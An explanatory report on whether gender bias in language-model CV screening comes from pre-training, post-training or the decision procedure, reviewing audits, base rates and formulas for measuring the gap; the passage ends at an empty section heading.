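# Gender bias in AI candidate screening: does it come from the training data or from the model?

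## How language models screen candidates and where bias can enter

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions, and employers now use such models to score CVs, rank candidates and decide who gets an interview. Researchers test these systems with applications that are identical except for a sign of gender, usually a first name, and the results often differ. Researchers disagree about whether the difference comes from the text the model first learned from, the later training that turned it into an assistant, or the way a model learns and makes decisions.

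In a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, 27% of respondents said their organisation used AI in recruiting. The share that screens candidates with AI is presumably lower, because recruiting also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews. However, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 39% overall. Because large employers receive many applications, the share of applicants who encounter these tools may be higher than the share of employers who use them. Surveys by firms with something to sell report much higher figures. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) takes its headline figure from Resume Genius, a CV-writing company that counted any use of AI by a hiring manager in any part of recruitment.

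The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank candidates from their CVs before any recruiter deals with them directly. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of these employers are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, so any bias in the model's output could affect applicants without a person catching it.

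### Four screening tasks

"Screening" covers several different operations, and the same model can show a gender gap on one of them and almost none on another.

The simplest way to screen candidates with a language model is to give it one CV and ask for a score. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told each model that it was a hiring manager filling a particular role and asked "how qualified do you feel this candidate is?", on a scale from 1 for completely unqualified to 10 for overqualified. Commercial prompts are longer. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had models assess each CV against six criteria, such as relevant skills and seniority, before giving a final score. Selecting candidates by score also requires a cutoff, which Anzenberg and colleagues set at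 the median. Two candidates can receive the same score, and a small gap in average scores affects selection only when it moves candidates across the cutoff.

When a model makes a yes/no decision, it sets the cutoff itself. Gerszberg and colleagues told the models that places were limited and asked, "Do you hire this candidate?" An employer might instead ask whether to invite the person to interview. A slight gender bias can change the answer for a borderline candidate, but not for one far above or below the cutoff.

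In a forced choice, the model gets two CVs and must pick one. In *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the right profession, one under a man's first name and one under a woman's. He then repeated each test with the names swapped, so that any real difference between the CVs cancelled out. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used pairs of CVs that differed in qualifications as well as in stated gender, race and disability status. The model had to answer "1" or "2", and they used a regression to separate the weight it gave to qualifications from the weight it gave to demographics. Because the model cannot declare a tie, it has to choose on some irrelevant basis when no relevant difference separates the candidates. That basis can be gender or the order of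 the CVs, which is why Wang and colleagues randomised the order.

Ranking by similarity works quite differently, because the model never gives a verdict. It converts each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. If one treats the list for a CV as an arrow *a* and the list for a job advert as an arrow *b*, the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

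cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system sorts the CVs by this number, and the recruiter reads from the top. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this process by adding names to the top of 554 CVs, comparing them with 571 job descriptions and keeping the most similar 10%. Adding a name slightly changes the numbers that represent the whole CV, which changes its place in the ranking.

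### Amazon's recruiting tool

Automated screening is older than language models, and its best-known failure came from its training data. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

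Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants list, such as programming languages, and to favour verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs. Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the models could still have used other proxies for gender, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

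This is a clear case of bias from training data. The system was trained on one firm's skewed records, and its ratings were skewed in the same direction.

A general-purpose language model is not trained on such a file of past applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the recruitment-software firm Eightfold.ai, compared general models with their company's own product. That product had learned from hiring data, as Amazon's did, while the general models received only a CV, a job description and a prompt. When a general model compares two accountants, it relies on what it learned from text and exercises that mostly had nothing to do with hiring. Many recent audits find a lean towards women, so one cannot assume that a general model leans the way Amazon's tool did. Finding the source of the bias requires knowing how developers make these models.

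### From corpus to assistant

Most companies keep their training data private. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the data and code for a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at each stage of development. Because these materials are public, much of the research on where bias arises uses Olmo models.

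Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses a corpus, a huge collection of web pages, academic papers and other text. For Olmo 3, this stage covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, the model learns to assign "she" a higher probability, without anyone labelling anything as a stereotype.

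The result is the base model, which does little but continue text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used Olmo 3 at each stage of training to generate stories about fictional workers. They had to give the base model the opening of a story, but could instruct the later versions to write one. The distinction between base model and assistant is not entirely sharp, however, because after the main run Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions and worked reasoning to prepare it for the next stage.

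Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict good answers to example requests. The SFT set for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 has about 2.15 million examples. Wang and colleagues count about 110,000 that concern safety, and these are the first place to look for training on how to treat people of different groups.

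Next comes preference training, in which each example holds a prompt with a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict people's judgements, then use its scores as a reward. Often no person chooses the better answer. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a large model and the worse ones from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the large one is generally superior. The model being trained could also pick up any other habit that distinguishes the large model from the small one.

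The last stage for Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to one problem and an automatic checker gives each a reward *r*. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each answer,

*A* = *r* − (average reward of the group),

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. For mathematics the checker compares the result with a known solution, and for programming it runs tests. Ettinger and colleagues also put ordinary conversation into this stage. There the checker is another language model that rates the reply between 0 and 1, so part of the "verifiable" reward is one model's opinion of another's prose.

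By the time an employer submits a CV, the model's training is normally over and its weights are fixed. The employer controls the prompt, which can include the role, the advert, the criteria and perhaps a warning about bias. The sample prompt from Anzenberg and colleagues ends with an instruction in capital letters not to judge candidates on gender, race or other protected attributes, and their software had already removed names from the CVs. The model uses the prompt and the CV to calculate probabilities for its next words. When it must answer "1" or "2", its choice depends on the probabilities of those two answers.

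### Four possible origins

A gender gap in the final verdict could have entered at several points along this path.

Gender bias in screening could come from the pre-training text. This text records who has held which jobs and how people write about them, and a model has to learn those patterns to predict the text well. If this is the source, some trace of the bias should be present in the base model. Finding no bias in the base model's behavior wouldn't rule this out, though, because the model might have learned an association between gender and competence but not use it until post-training teaches it to evaluate candidates.

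Gender bias could come from the data and judgements used in post-training. The example answers might treat women and men differently, or the people and models that rank answers might reward a certain way of talking about gender, which then affects how the model assesses CVs. If so, the gap in how the model treats women and men should appear or grow between one checkpoint and the next.

The training and decision procedures could themselves produce a gender gap. Models do not exactly reproduce the proportions in their training text, and a model may exaggerate a weak pattern or extend what it learned to cases the examples didn't cover. The step that turns probabilities into a decision can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose a model gives 51% probability to the woman's CV and 49% to the man's. If the software always takes the more probable answer, it will choose the woman every time, even though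 the probabilities differ by only two percentage points. The imbalance in the decisions can therefore be larger than the imbalance in any dataset.

Bias can also enter through the prompt and the task. A forced choice requires the model to pick one candidate where a score would have allowed a tie, and a sentence about the company's commitment to diversity might shift the answer. The prompt probably doesn't fully explain the bias, since wording can bring out or suppress a tendency that must have come from training. These sources can also combine. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) hypothesizes, mainly about race, that early models reproduced patterns in their pre-training data and that successive generations of post-training then pushed the bias the other way.

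### Why "data or model" is an ambiguous question

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Developers apply post-training to an existing model, so a researcher who finds a gap in the assistant and none in the base model may well blame the model, or its "alignment", the usual name for training that fits a model to human norms and preferences. But post-training also uses data, such as example answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and problems with rewards attached. Another researcher could therefore describe the same finding as bias from training data, and both would be right. Wang and colleagues use both descriptions, attributing the demographic effects to alignment and then tracing differences between groups partly to the make-up of the alignment data. Rozado, undecided about the cause, lists "pretraining data, post-training or other unknown factors", which mentions data only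 for pre-training.

The distinction matters in practice because a developer who is told that "the data" is at fault needs to know whether that means trillions of tokens from pre-training or a few million examples from post-training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training and the other base stages took about 47 days on a large cluster, and post-training took about nine. Specifying the stage removes most of the confusion, but three positions remain on where the bias comes from.

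On the pre-training view, the bias begins in the corpus, where the model learns the associations in human writing between gender, occupation and merit. Post-training may hide or redirect these associations, but on this view it does not create them.

According to the post-training position, a base model has little gender preference in hiring decisions, and the training that turns it into an assistant creates one or greatly strengthens it. The bias would then come from the examples, preference data and rewards that developers choose.

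The third position is that bias comes from how the model generalises from its training data and how it chooses between equally qualified candidates. People who hold this view would expect a gender gap to persist even if developers balanced the data at every stage.

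## How gender bias is measured, and against which base rate

To test whether gender bias comes from the training data or the model, researchers need a measure of the gender gap and a base rate to compare it with. They use several base rates, and the same output can count as bias against women under one and in their favour under another.

### The correspondence experiment

Most audits of hiring by people or software are correspondence experiments, which compare responses to applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) counts more than 70 such experiments on gender since 1983, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers in over 26 countries.

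Their definition of bias works for people and models alike. For job opening *i*, let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the decision if the applicant appears to be a woman and *Y*ᵢ(0) the decision if the same applicant appears to be a man, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. Over *N* openings,

gender bias = (1/*N*) × Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)].

An opening where only the woman would get a callback adds 1 to the sum, and one where only the man would get a callback subtracts 1. These cases offset each other, so the measured bias can be zero even with plenty of discrimination in both directions.

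An employer who received the same CV under two different names would probably notice, so researchers often send each employer only one version, choosing at random between a woman's name and a man's. The employers who see a woman's name are then, on average, like those who see a man's, so the difference in callback rates estimates the effect of the name. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can submit both versions in separate sessions. The qualifications and wording are the same, so only the changed name can explain a consistent difference. However, models' answers often vary somewhat at random, so researchers need to repeat each test.

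An audit can isolate the effect of gender by comparing scores for versions of the same application that differ in gender. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Women got the top score more often than men, but the estimate was imprecise, and the women might have been better candidates. The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Across the eight models they tested, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male versions of the same applications.

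### What a name signals besides gender

The experiment measures the effect of the gender signal, but a first name can also suggest age, class and ethnicity. If "Margaret" gets a lower score than "Jason", the model may be responding to a name that sounds older. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Unfair*, cite earlier work that found both validity and ethical problems with using names as a proxy for gender. They instead used pronouns in English and gendered job titles in Italian, where a male lawyer is an *avvocato* and a female lawyer is an *avvocata*.

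Using many names reduces the risk that one odd name skews the result. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and gender, choosing those in North Carolina's voter file that most strongly signalled that combination. When asked to state each candidate's race and gender, the models gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time in most cases. This confirms that the models could infer race and gender from the names, though they may also have inferred class.

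Removing the name does not hide gender either, because a CV can still mention a women's college, a maternity break or a husband. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues, models could still infer gender accurately, and the differences in selection rates between the real male and female applicants hardly changed. This seriously limits name-swapping tests, because a system that ignored names but marked down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's tool did, would pass them.

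### Five base rates

The simplest base rate is equal treatment. Two CVs that differ only in the candidate's gender should get the same score and the same chance of an interview, and a model forced to choose between them should pick the woman half the time. Applying this standard requires no facts about the labour market, because the candidates do not differ in any way relevant to the job.

Labour-force share is the percentage of an occupation's workers who are women. Researchers mostly use it when the prompt leaves gender open, for example when they ask a model for stories about a carpenter and count how many of the carpenters are women. The figure depends on the country and on how researchers match job titles to official categories. Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" to all life, physical and social science occupations in the US statistics. They treat the workforce figures as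 a reference point, not a target, which seems right because past barriers to women's employment helped produce those figures.

Corpus share is the percentage of an occupation's gendered mentions in the training text that are female. It is the natural base rate for testing whether a model reproduces or exaggerates the gender imbalance in that text, but that doesn't make it a fair one. It is also hard to measure. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) measured it for Dolma, the corpus of an earlier Olmo model, by counting gendered words in the same sentence as a job title. That method counts "the nurse handed him his coat" as a male mention of a nurse, although the man is presumably the patient.

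Whether a real employer's shortlist under-selects women depends on the gender mix of the applicant pool. Women made up 67% of the applicants in the Texas data, so a shortlist with 60% women would have under-selected them. US regulators look at the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 80% or less is a warning sign. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish such ratios, but it does not require them to act on a disparity. The ratio reflects both how the system treats applicants and any real differences between them. It also depends on the cutoff. In the Texas data, women did better than men when only a score of 5 counted as selection, while a cutoff of 3 or 4 produced near-parity.

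The last base rate is the gender gap in human recruiters' decisions. An employer deciding whether to replace a recruiter with a model needs to know this gap, although, like the labour-force share, it is not a standard of fairness.

### The gap human recruiters show

Galos and Coppock obtained data from 57 of the field experiments and found an average advantage for women of 1.2 percentage points in callbacks. They attach little importance to this average, because it depends on which jobs researchers happened to choose. Instead they split the experiments by occupation and related the gap to *x*, the share of workers in the occupation who are women, from 0 to 1:

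expected gap = −3.02 + 8.15*x* percentage points.

Being a woman lowers the callback rate by about 3 points in an occupation with no women and raises it by about 5 points in one with only women. The effect is zero where women are roughly 37% of the workforce. *Errata On Galos and Coppock (2023)* lists five small corrections, none of which affects this relationship.

Employers may no longer prefer men for male-typed jobs. Schaerer and colleagues' *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) analysed 44 years of field experiments and found that the preference for men in male-typed and mixed jobs disappeared from 2009 onwards and, if anything, slightly reversed. Discrimination against men in female-typed jobs stayed stable throughout.

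These two results are hard to reconcile fully. Galos and Coppock pool experiments from the 1980s onwards, which could make the penalty for women look larger than it now is, but their slope barely changes when they control for the year. They also fit one straight line through all occupations, whereas the other analysis sorts jobs into types and follows each type over time. Women applying for male-typed jobs probably now face at most a small penalty. Both analyses find that men are at a disadvantage when applying for female-typed jobs.

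Evidence from the United States alone fits this reading. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 experiments with 243,202 applications and found no statistically significant gender gap in callbacks overall. Employers favoured female applicants more in occupations with a higher share of women, but skill level, pay and prestige did not predict this preference. The ratio of men's callback rate to women's was about 0.47 for nurses, meaning that men got callbacks at less than half the rate of women. It was about 1.6 for engineers, but with a margin of error wide enough to include no gap. In information technology, which is also mostly male, it was close to 1.

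The link between women's share and the gap held for applicants whose names suggested they were White. Park and Oh found no significant link for Black applicants, though they had less data for this group. The human base rate therefore depends partly on the race that the names suggest, so an audit comparing a model with human recruiters should ideally use similar names.

All these experiments stop at the callback or interview invitation, because a fictitious applicant cannot attend an interview. They are therefore a reasonable match for CV screening, which happens at the same stage, but not for hiring as a whole.

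### The formulas

For decisions, the most direct measure is the difference in selection rates:

*D* = (women selected / women considered) − (men selected / men considered).

Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because the standard regression for yes/no outcomes produces one. If *p* is the selection rate for women and *q* the rate for men,

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

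An odds ratio of 1 means no gap, but larger values are easy to misread. If a model selects 60% of women and 50% of men, the difference is 10 points and women are 1.2 times as likely to be selected, but the odds ratio is 1.5. If it selects 6% of women and 5% of men, women are still 1.2 times as likely to be selected, but the difference is 1 point and the odds ratio is about 1.21. Results from a forced choice are also easy to misread. If the woman wins 55% of the time, the man wins 45%, so the difference in selection rates is 10 points, not 5.

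When a model scores candidates, researchers subtract the men's average score from the women's. They often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, so they can compare models that use the scale differently.

When the output is a mix of men and women, such as the characters in a thousand stories, the total variation distance measures how far that mix *P* is from a reference mix *R*:

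TVD = ½ × ( |*P*(women) − *R*(women)| + |*P*(men) − *R*(men)| ).

With two genders, this measure is the absolute difference between the two shares of women. It has no direction, so 30% women and 70% women are equally far from parity. Thaler and colleagues average it over occupations to get a single stereotyping score for a model or a corpus.

They measure amplification as the model's average share of women across occupations minus the corpus's:

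amplification = mean output share − mean corpus share.

A positive result from this formula means that women appear more often in the output than in the corpus. If women were a minority in the corpus, that can mean the imbalance has shrunk, although "amplified bias" suggests it has grown. The averaging can also hide changes. If the share of women rises by 20 points for nurses and falls by 20 points for engineers, the formula gives zero, although the model has exaggerated both stereotypes.

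### One model, several verdicts

In a hypothetical occupation, women make up 20% of the workers and 12% of the occupation's gendered mentions in the corpus. When researchers ask for stories about people in this job, women make up 10% of the base model's characters and 30% of the final model's.

| Base rate | Women's share | Base model (10%) | Final model (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | −40 points | −20 points |
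| Labour-force share | 20% | −10 points | +10 points |
| Corpus share | 12% | −2 points | +18 points |

The final model is biased against women relative to parity but in their favour relative to the workforce. Compared with the corpus, the formula gives it an amplification of 18 points. But if amplification means a larger imbalance than the one in the text, the base model amplifies, because men go from 88% of mentions to 90% of characters, whereas the final model reduces the imbalance. By total variation distance, both models are exactly 0.10 from the labour-force share, on opposite sides.

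In every row, the final model's share of women is 20 points higher than the base model's, whichever base rate we subtract. This is a great advantage of comparing checkpoints to find where bias comes from, since people who disagree about the right base rate can still agree on how much the share changed during post-training. But the comparison needs prompts that work the same way for both models, which is difficult when one of them can only continue text.

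The remaining base rates need information that stories do not contain. If the final model produced a shortlist that was 30% women, that share would be too low for an applicant pool with 40% women and too high for one with 25%, assuming equally qualified applicants. When the base rate is human recruiters' behaviour, the line fitted by Galos and Coppock predicts a gap of about 1.4 points in men's favour in an occupation with 20% women, so a model that treated identical CVs equally there would be less biased against women than the average recruiter.

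The stories a model writes about a job do not show how it would score identical CVs. It could write mostly about men in that job and still give a man and a woman with the same CV the same score.

### Why women's share of an occupation does not show who is qualified

Someone might defend a model that prefers men for this job by pointing out that 80% of the people who do it are men. This confuses the chance that a qualified person is a woman with the chance that a woman who applies is qualified. Bayes' rule connects the two:

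*P*(qualified given woman) = *P*(woman given qualified) × *P*(qualified) / *P*(woman).

Here *P*(woman) is women's share of the applicants and *P*(qualified) is the share of all applicants who are qualified. Labour statistics provide at best a rough value for *P*(woman given qualified) and no value for the other two.

In each of three hypothetical pools of 100 applicants, 10 women and 40 men are qualified. Women are therefore 20% of the qualified applicants, the same as their share of the workforce. The pools differ only in how many women apply.

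| Women applying | Men applying | Chance that a woman is qualified | Chance that a man is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10/20 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% |
| 12 | 88 | 10/12 = 83% | 40/88 = 45% |
| 40 | 60 | 10/40 = 25% | 40/60 = 67% |

The labour-force share is the same in all three pools, yet a woman is as likely to be qualified as a man in one, much more likely in another and much less likely in the third. The important comparison is between women's share of the qualified applicants and their share of all applicants, and either could plausibly be larger. Women who expect unfavourable treatment may apply only when they are very well prepared, while a recruitment campaign aimed at women may attract many beginners.

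### When gender would carry information

In the pool with 12 women, an employer who knew only the candidates' gender would do better by picking a woman. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer who lacks information about an individual relies on a belief about the group. That belief can be accurate or a false stereotype. In taste-based discrimination, the employer prefers one group regardless of its members' productivity.

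A correct belief about the group adds less to a prediction when the CV is more complete. In that pool, the odds of being qualified are 10 to 2 for a woman and 40 to 48 for a man. Suppose the CV shows a certificate that is three times as common among qualified applicants as among unqualified ones, for both genders. The probability of being qualified is then 94% for a woman with the certificate and 71% for a man with it. If the certificate is 100 times as common among qualified applicants, the probabilities are 99.8% and 98.8%, and gender hardly matters. A large gap in a model's results is therefore hard to justify as correct use of base rates when the CVs contain detailed, relevant evidence.

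Employers draw inferences about what a CV leaves out. *Is there (gendered) discrimination against parents in the hiring process?* pools 23 correspondence experiments from 11 countries and finds a penalty that comes mainly from anticipated parenthood, not from children the applicant already has, and falls almost exclusively on women. Employers seem to be guessing at future absences, which would be statistical discrimination, but the penalty could also reflect a dislike of employing mothers. Galos and Coppock explain that correspondence experiments cannot separate these two kinds of explanation, because an employer can always draw further inferences about what a CV omits, however much information on productivity it contains. Audits of language models have the same problem, because a gap in scores could come from a learned inference about missing information or from a direct association between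 gender and approval.

Employment law generally forbids both. Gaebler and colleagues describe its usual aim as treating similarly qualified applicants similarly, whatever their gender or race. In the United States this holds even when the generalisation is true. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average. The Court reasoned that the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. Similarly, in the pool where most female applicants are unqualified, a woman with a strong CV should not lose the job because of the other 30. An employer who needs the missing information can ask for it or set a test.

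Equal treatment is the appropriate base rate for identical CVs, though labour-force share may be a sensible one for stories about unnamed workers.

### Comparisons with labour statistics since 2023

Much of the early work on chat models used labour statistics. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The pronoun could refer to either person. Each of the 15 sentences paired a job that people see as male with one that people see as female, and the researchers varied the pronoun and the order of the jobs. With "she", the models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the female-typed job as the male-typed one. With "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the male-typed job. The models noted the ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the sentence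 also named the two people, as in "John, the doctor, phoned Mary, the nurse", the models matched pronoun to name in at least 97% of cases, even against the stereotype, which shows they could use evidence of gender when the sentence included it.

Kotek and colleagues then compared how often the models chose each job with women's and men's shares of that job in the BLS figures, and with ratings of how male or female people think it is. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", the models' choices agreed better with the ratings (0.67) than with the BLS figures (0.50). For "she", the two values were nearly the same (0.49 and 0.46), so the finding that the models' choices match perceptions better than actual job shares comes mostly from the results for "he".

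The researchers also concluded that the models amplify stereotypes about women, because "she" led to female-typed jobs more often, and to male-typed jobs less often, than either the ratings or the BLS figures would suggest. This is amplification relative to public opinion and the workforce. They did not measure the training text, so the result doesn't show whether the models amplify the stereotypes in it. The task itself probably contributed to the amplification, because the models gave the same answer all three times in 90% of cases, and choices this consistent can exaggerate the underlying difference in probability.

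In newer comparisons, the stereotypes persist, but the overall balance has often moved towards women. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models on 40 occupations grouped using BLS data. Almost all the models overused "she" for female-typed jobs and "he" for male-typed ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old models, used "she" in more than 45% of their completions for female-typed jobs and "he" in less than 4%.

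In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Gadhia and colleagues, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, likewise found that Olmo 3 defaulted to women more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

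These results are compatible, because a model can rank occupations correctly by their share of women and still get the shares wrong. Suppose that women are 5% of carpenters, 40% of doctors and 90% of nurses, but in a model's stories they are 30%, 75% and 99%. The rank correlation with the labour statistics is perfect, but the model over-represents women in every job. A study will describe this model as reproducing stereotypes if it reports only the correlation, and as favouring women if it reports only the average share.

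## What audits of AI screening have found

Audits of hiring models differ on which gender benefits. In some, the models pick the woman for almost every job, while in others most models pick the man. A study from November 2026 found almost no gap on average, but only because women lost out in some occupations and men in others.

A single headline figure for the gender gap combines two quantities. One is the level, which is the average gap across all the jobs in an audit. The other is the slope, which is how much the gap shifts in women's favour as their share of the occupation rises. Audits of language models mostly agree about the slope, which has the same direction as in the field experiments on human recruiters. They disagree about the level, which makes it harder to explain with a theory of where the bias comes from.

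### Forced choices between a man and a woman

Audits have found the most consistent preference for women when models must choose between a man and a woman. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gives the full results of the 22-model experiment, first released in May 2025 as a preprint with the same title. Thirteen models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, with instructions to leave out names and hints of gender. Rozado then had each of the 22 models choose between a man and a woman for every job description, and choose again in a fresh session with the names swapped. About 0.4% of the 30,800 decisions were unusable, for example because the model refused to choose.

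The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%. All 22 models showed a statistically significant preference for women. The preference was no weaker in larger models or in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models chose women more often in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters was small enough to be due to chance.

Women did even better in professions where more women work. The correlation between their success rate and their share of the profession in the United States was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These models therefore showed familiar stereotypes about who does which job, as well as a general preference for women.

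Rozado also tested whether the names were responsible. When he added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the women's share of wins rose to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman, A won 52.3% of the time, apparently because of a slight bias toward the letter A. When he alternated the labels between men and women, the gender gap disappeared.

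That last result is mainly a check on the experiment. With gender hidden and each label going equally to both sides, gender could not affect the result. This confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show that hiding names would work on real CVs, where Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer gender from other details.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for that candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second. Women won 1.32 times as often as men, and first-listed candidates won 1.74 times as often as second-listed ones. If these odds simply multiply, a woman wins about 70% of the time when listed first and about 43% when listed second. If an employer always listed the man first, the model would seem to prefer men.

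Candidates with "he/him" or "she/her" after their names won 53.0% of comparisons against candidates without pronouns, and the effect held for both men and women. When two CVs are about equally good, these models' choices seem to depend on small surface features, including whether the candidate has a woman's name.

The CVs in Rozado's study were all synthetic and closely matched, which is when a small preference is most likely to affect the choice. Rozado argues that employers choosing among finalists often face close matches too. That is a fair point about the last stage of hiring, but less so about a first pass through several hundred applications of very uneven quality. Wang and colleagues varied the candidates' qualifications as well as their gender and still found an advantage for women, so close matching cannot fully explain the advantage.

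### Ratings of the same CVs

The gap almost vanished when Rozado had the same models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. The women's average was higher by only 0.09 standard deviations. No single model's gap was statistically significant, although with a pooled result as strong as his, at least some individual models would normally have a significant gap.

Ratings and choices differ partly because two CVs can both get a 9 but only one can win a forced choice. That probably does not explain the whole difference. If the CV that would get the higher rating always won, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would let the woman win about 53% of the time, assuming bell-shaped scores and no ties. The rating gap would have to be two or three times as large to produce 56.9%. Comparing a man and a woman side by side therefore seems to add to the preference.

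However, a forced choice does not always produce a gender gap. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (2026) used the same format to study assigning nurses to patients rather than hiring. Three recent models, from DeepSeek, xAI and Google, scored a male and a female nurse and then had to pick one. For technical tasks, the two nurses' scores were equal on average, and the models always picked the nurse labelled Candidate A. The same happened for tasks such as educating patients. Men and women were Candidate A equally often, so each gender got exactly half the assignments.

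For intimate care, however, the male nurse scored 3.6 points lower on average and got only 25% of the assignments. Gender therefore affected the choice only where the task made it relevant. In the other tasks, the models chose between equally matched nurses by the order in which they were listed. The models Rozado tested also strongly favored the first candidate, but they still picked women more often. It is unclear why gender acts as a tie-breaker in hiring but not in assigning nurses to technical work. It may just be a difference between models, since the nursing audit had only 540 observations and tested three models with their reasoning switched off.

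### Promotions and layoffs

If models simply favoured women, they should also choose them less often for bad outcomes. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested this with 20 models. In each scenario, the model read two documents, one about a man and one about a woman, and had to choose one person. Twelve scenarios involved something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and another twelve involved something unpleasant, such as a layoff, an eviction or the blame for a failed project. Rozado again repeated each choice with the genders swapped.

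In the desirable scenarios, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, almost the same as in the CV experiment. The preference was significant in ten of the twelve scenarios, all but the two medical ones. In the unpleasant scenarios, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time, a difference from an even split that was negligible in practice. The only unpleasant scenario with a significant gap was a relationship dispute, where the models blamed the man more often.

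This asymmetry counts against the idea that the models simply favor women. If they did, they should have picked men for about 56% of the layoffs and evictions, but they picked men for 51.3%.

Two tendencies could combine to give this result. Let *s* be a tendency to pick the woman whatever the choice is about, and *v* a tendency to treat her favourably, both in percentage points away from 50. In desirable scenarios they add up, and in unpleasant ones they work against each other:

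*s* + *v* = 6.4 and *s* − *v* = −1.3.

Solving these gives *s* = 2.55 and *v* = 3.85. On this reading, somewhat under half of the apparent favouritism is only a habit of naming the woman. Alternatively, the documents about layoffs and evictions may have differed more clearly from each other, so gender had less effect on the choice. Rozado's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a theory that attributes the hiring gap to a general attitude to women must also explain the layoff results.

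### Audits that scored one CV at a time

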